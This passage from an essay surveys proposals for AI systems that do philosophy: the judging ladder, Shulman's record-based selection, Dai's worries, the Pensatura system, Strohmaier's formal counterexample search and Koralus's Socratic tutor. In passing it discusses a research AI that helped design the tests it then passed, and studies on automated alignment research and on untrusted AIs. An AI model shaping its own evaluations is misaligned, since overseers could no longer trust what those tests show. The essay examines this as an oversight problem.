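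The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points. The correct answer is whatever the experts preferred, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. The ladder has the same problem, since human philosophers would grade the first generation in the same way.

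Even so, the results fit poorly with the ladder's premise. An older model had written some proposals that the researchers liked, but newer models could barely pick them out. For these models, occasionally producing a good proposal seems to have been easier than recognising one. Philosophy may be different, since newer models were usually better than older ones at rating the philosophical arguments in the dataset of conceptual arguments.

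Judging only 60% of pairs correctly would not matter much if the mistakes were random. Developers would use thousands of comparisons in each round, and random mistakes would mostly cancel out, as they did for the 101 independent voters who were each right 60% of the time. But Baig and colleagues found some evidence of a mistake that wouldn't cancel out. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it. A philosopher graded that way would learn to stick to the question, even when the best reply was that the question was confused.

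### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, is arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, another on general principles, and a third might strongly prefer simple theories. They would all answer questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers. People would then put their philosophical questions to whichever AI had done best, or to a mixture of the best few.

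Under this plan, people need to know only how to grade answers to the checkable questions. They don't have to understand any philosophy, or even the method of reasoning that scores best. They rely on the AI's good record instead, as a patient takes lithium because earlier patients got better. But doctors tested lithium on the illness they wanted to treat, whereas this plan tests an AI on checkable questions and relies on it for philosophical ones.

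How much the plan achieves therefore depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated. If 100 AIs' scores on checkable questions follow a bell curve, the best should score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the two skills are linearly related, its expected lead over the average on the uncheckable questions is 2.5 multiplied by the correlation. This gives a lead of 2 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.8, but only 0.5 if it is 0.2. Testing 1,000 AIs would raise that 0.5 to about 0.65, so finding checkable questions that are more like philosophy would help far more than testing extra AIs.

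The correlation could even be negative. An AI that gave no weight to anything it couldn't measure might be excellent at physics and conclude that there is nothing wrong with pain, because no instrument detects wrongness. Many other AIs would predict equally well despite having different values. One that cared about fish and one that cared only about people could be equally good at predicting the tides, elections and the spread of a disease, and no number of such questions would distinguish them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough if an AI starts with the wrong moral intuitions, but hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least lack common human biases, such as caring too little about harms too large to picture.

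Recent tests of AIs as researchers suggest that skill doesn't carry over very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AIs look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception, that public benchmarks could measure. The AIs' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem in AI research and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score.

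So AIs do very well when they can see how an experiment turned out, yet similar models did little better than chance on TASTE, where they saw only the proposals. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. None of these studies is about philosophy, and the AIs in Shulman's plan would be much more capable. But present models already combine great skill on measurable tasks with poor judgement elsewhere, so developers can't assume that such skill will bring good judgement.

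Developers could also train AIs only on texts from before 1700 and see which ways of reasoning came closest to the truth on philosophical questions that scientists have since answered. One of Wallace's examples is whether matter consists of atoms. This would be a better and more direct test than forecasting elections, but there are few such questions. They may also be untypical, since scientists may have settled the ones that were suited to scientific reasoning.

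### Not knowing what makes philosophy good

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, has worried for years that nobody knows what makes philosophical reasoning good, even though people can do some philosophy. Mathematicians can say what a proof is, so they can write a program that recognises one, but nobody can do the same for a good argument about free will. The ladder's judges would therefore be grading by a standard that no one could state. Shulman's plan would test for something else, in the hope that whatever passed also met that standard.

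In 2024 Dai compared AI philosophy with the hands in AI-generated pictures. Image generators could already produce a convincing face or landscape, but often gave people six fingers. Dai thought that future AIs might be similarly bad at philosophy compared with everything else they did. Image generators have since become much better at hands, largely because anyone can spot and report an extra finger. Few people could notice a comparable error in philosophy, and those who could wouldn't agree about which arguments contained one.

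People may be able to build something good without defining what makes it good. They spoke grammatically for thousands of years before anyone wrote down a rule of grammar, and language models learned to write grammatically from examples. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument from evolution, noting that people have some philosophical knowledge even though they weren't selected for it. If people can know that the universe is more than five minutes old, which nobody can verify directly, an AI can presumably learn such things too.

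The comparison with grammar is only partly encouraging. Nearly every sentence in a published book is grammatical, so a model that imitates books will learn good grammar. But philosophy books often contradict one another, so many of their conclusions must be false. A model that imitates them will learn how philosophers write and argue, and perhaps what most of them believe. To reason better than they do, it also needs some signal about which of them reasoned well, and Dai worries that people don't know how to provide one.

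Dai has also worried that AIs may seem to get better at philosophy faster than they really do. People are unlikely to take moral instructions from a clumsy chatbot, but they might take them from one that wrote like Parfit, even though the quality of its writing would be weak evidence that it was right.

### Philosophy on demand

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying to build such an adviser. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes their system, Pensatura, which is meant to provide "philosophy on demand" to people making important decisions. They are starting with questions about AI research and hope to extend the system to policymaking and medicine. In one of Clay's examples, an AI laboratory has to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests it then passed. The decision depends on how much those tests prove and on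 what would justify trusting a machine with the work.

Pensatura divides a question into many AI tasks for finding sources, developing arguments, raising objections and putting together an answer. It keeps all of this work so that later inquiries can use or challenge it. Every argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and someone can object to that claim as well as to the premises. The system also distinguishes a philosopher's original argument from any improved version. It uses Lean to check the arguments it can express formally, and it has some means of assessing probabilities.

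Unlike the ladder, Pensatura is supposed to leave a record that people can inspect, but the record may be too large for anyone to read. Clay says the system processes about 2 billion tokens a day. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 1.5 billion words. Reading a day's worth would take 12,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. Much of this must be text that the system rereads, but Clay expects usage to grow to hundreds of billions of tokens a day by the end of March 2027.

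The people at the laboratory would need to find the few premises that their decision depended on, but they wouldn't need to read everything. If the system's answer was that the tests justified a limited amount of authority, they could ask what would happen if the research system had known which tests it would face. If the answer changed completely, they would know what to investigate next. They would then have a useful part of what they need to understand why the answer holds. For the rest, they would rely on the system to have found the important objections, and the record wouldn't include any that the system missed.

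Justin Weinberg, who runs Daily Nous, wrote in his introduction to Clay's post that he was ambivalent about the project. He doubts that philosophy consists of answers, dislikes the drive for "philosophical efficiency", and worries about what the technology might one day replace. He also thinks the machine would be fascinating and philosophically important if it came close to working.

Somebody at the laboratory could reply that they have to decide by next month and need an answer. That is a good reply to the complaint about efficiency, but Weinberg's doubt about answers is harder to dismiss, even for people in a hurry, because philosophers often help by changing the question. If the laboratory asks how much authority to give the research system, a philosopher might ask why anyone let the system help write its own tests. Pensatura could raise this too, but only if its developers count giving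 a customer a different question as success. Clay invites philosophers to help decide what should count as success, but until they do, the project has the problem that Dai describes.

### Searching at scale

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) argues for a different use of large amounts of computing. AIs could turn published theories into formal ones, thousands at a time, and search for counterexamples. Strohmaier, who works in both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, expects AI systems to drive much philosophical research without any great leap in their abilities. He thinks philosophy suits them because a question in metaphysics may require results from the study of meaning, the theory of knowledge and physics, and no human can keep up with all of these. He agrees that their prose is often terrible, that they tend to focus too much on minor technical points, and that there is no well-documented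 case so far of an AI solving a philosophical problem.

This plan needs less trust than the others, at least when the search finds something. Readers could judge for themselves whether Gettier's cases refuted the old definition of knowledge. If a machine examined ten million imaginary cases and printed the three most damaging to a theory, a philosopher could judge those three without knowing anything about the rest. It wouldn't matter whether the machine understood them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly argues that people can give even an untrusted AI a safety research task if anyone can easily measure how well it has done.

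If the search finds nothing, people can't tell whether the theory is correct or the machine searched in the wrong places. They also have to check that the formal theory matches what the philosopher meant, since a counterexample to a bad translation doesn't refute the original. If an AI has translated thousands of theories, people can check only a sample of the translations, though they can look closely at any theory the machine marks as refuted.

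Strohmaier thinks this will work best in areas such as decision theory, where people can verify the results. Elsewhere, he expects AIs to show which positions a reasonable person could hold after weighing everything, and to try out different ways of combining philosophers' judgements. Somebody would still have to choose among these methods. For example, suppose three philosophers advise a fishing authority on whether to require crews to stun their catch, and each philosopher supports the rule only if he or she accepts both reasons for it.

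| | Fish feel pain | Their pain would justify the rule | Crews should have to stun fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philosopher B | Yes | No | No |
| Philosopher C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the philosophers accepts each reason for the rule, but a majority rejects the rule itself. The authority should adopt the rule if it combines their views about the reasons, but not if it combines their conclusions. A machine could find thousands of such conflicts and describe them clearly, but the officials would have to understand this conflict well enough to decide which method was fairer.

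Strohmaier also says that results will improve as people spend more on computing, because there is always another counterexample to consider. This means whoever pays decides when to stop. A fishing company could pay for a search for objections to the view that fish feel pain, without looking for any to the opposite view. Even if every objection it published were good, officials could get a badly distorted picture of the debate. To correct it, they would need to know what each side had searched for and how thoroughly.

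### An AI that asks the questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, would rather have AI help people reach their own answers. He thinks modern life gives people more decisions than they can handle, so they will need AI's help to act effectively. But if the AI decides how to present their choices, the result may be what he calls "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities gradually stop being their own.

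Koralus compares this with nudges, which change what people do without removing any of their options. For example, an employer might enrol everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out, because many people will keep the default. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that they are unavoidable, since every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus answers that many ways of presenting a choice lead to roughly the same results, and that a city can have a layout that nobody planned. He would worry much more about a single AI system that nudged everyone, even kindly, than about one employer's pension plan.

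His alternative is a Socratic AI that would ask questions to help a person think, keep the subject simple enough to manage, and leave the judgement to them. If it worked, the person who benefited would also understand the reasoning. The AI might ask someone considering giving up meat whether it would matter if the animals had lived well, and then whether the same reasoning applied to eggs. Alison Hills thinks Eleanor lacks the abilities needed to answer such questions.

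Plato's *Meno* has an example of this kind of teaching. Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy doubles the sides, which makes the area four times as large. By asking more questions, Socrates leads him to see his mistake and eventually to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. Socrates says that the boy now has true opinions, which are like a dream, and that he would need to answer the same questions many times and in different ways before he had knowledge.

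However, Socrates knew the answer and chose questions that led to it. A tutor that asked about free will would either have an answer in mind, and its questions could then steer people as effectively as any nudge, or have no idea where the questions should lead. A good human teacher avoids both problems by asking questions that challenge every view, including the teacher's own. An AI could do the same, and developers could test it by checking whether people who started with opposite views became better at defending them or merely came to agree with the AI.

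Making people do the thinking also doesn't guarantee that they learn more. The Turkish students with the hint-giving tutor did no better on the test than those without AI. And a tutor can't teach an argument that no human can follow. It could only help people think about the parts they could grasp, such as the premises or what the conclusion would mean for a crab.

Officials with a deadline might not have time for this kind of conversation. They could combine the two approaches by accepting an AI's assessment of the technical evidence about fish nerves and using a tutor to work out how much a fish's pain should count. They would then understand the part of the decision the public is most likely to hold them responsible for.

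Koralus also hopes that people who think for themselves will correct one another, which they can't do if they all take the same advice. Barnett's team loses this benefit when everybody copies Vi. A tutor would preserve the benefit only if it didn't lead everyone to overlook the same things. If a million people discussed meat with one AI and it never asked them about fish, most of them might never think about fish.
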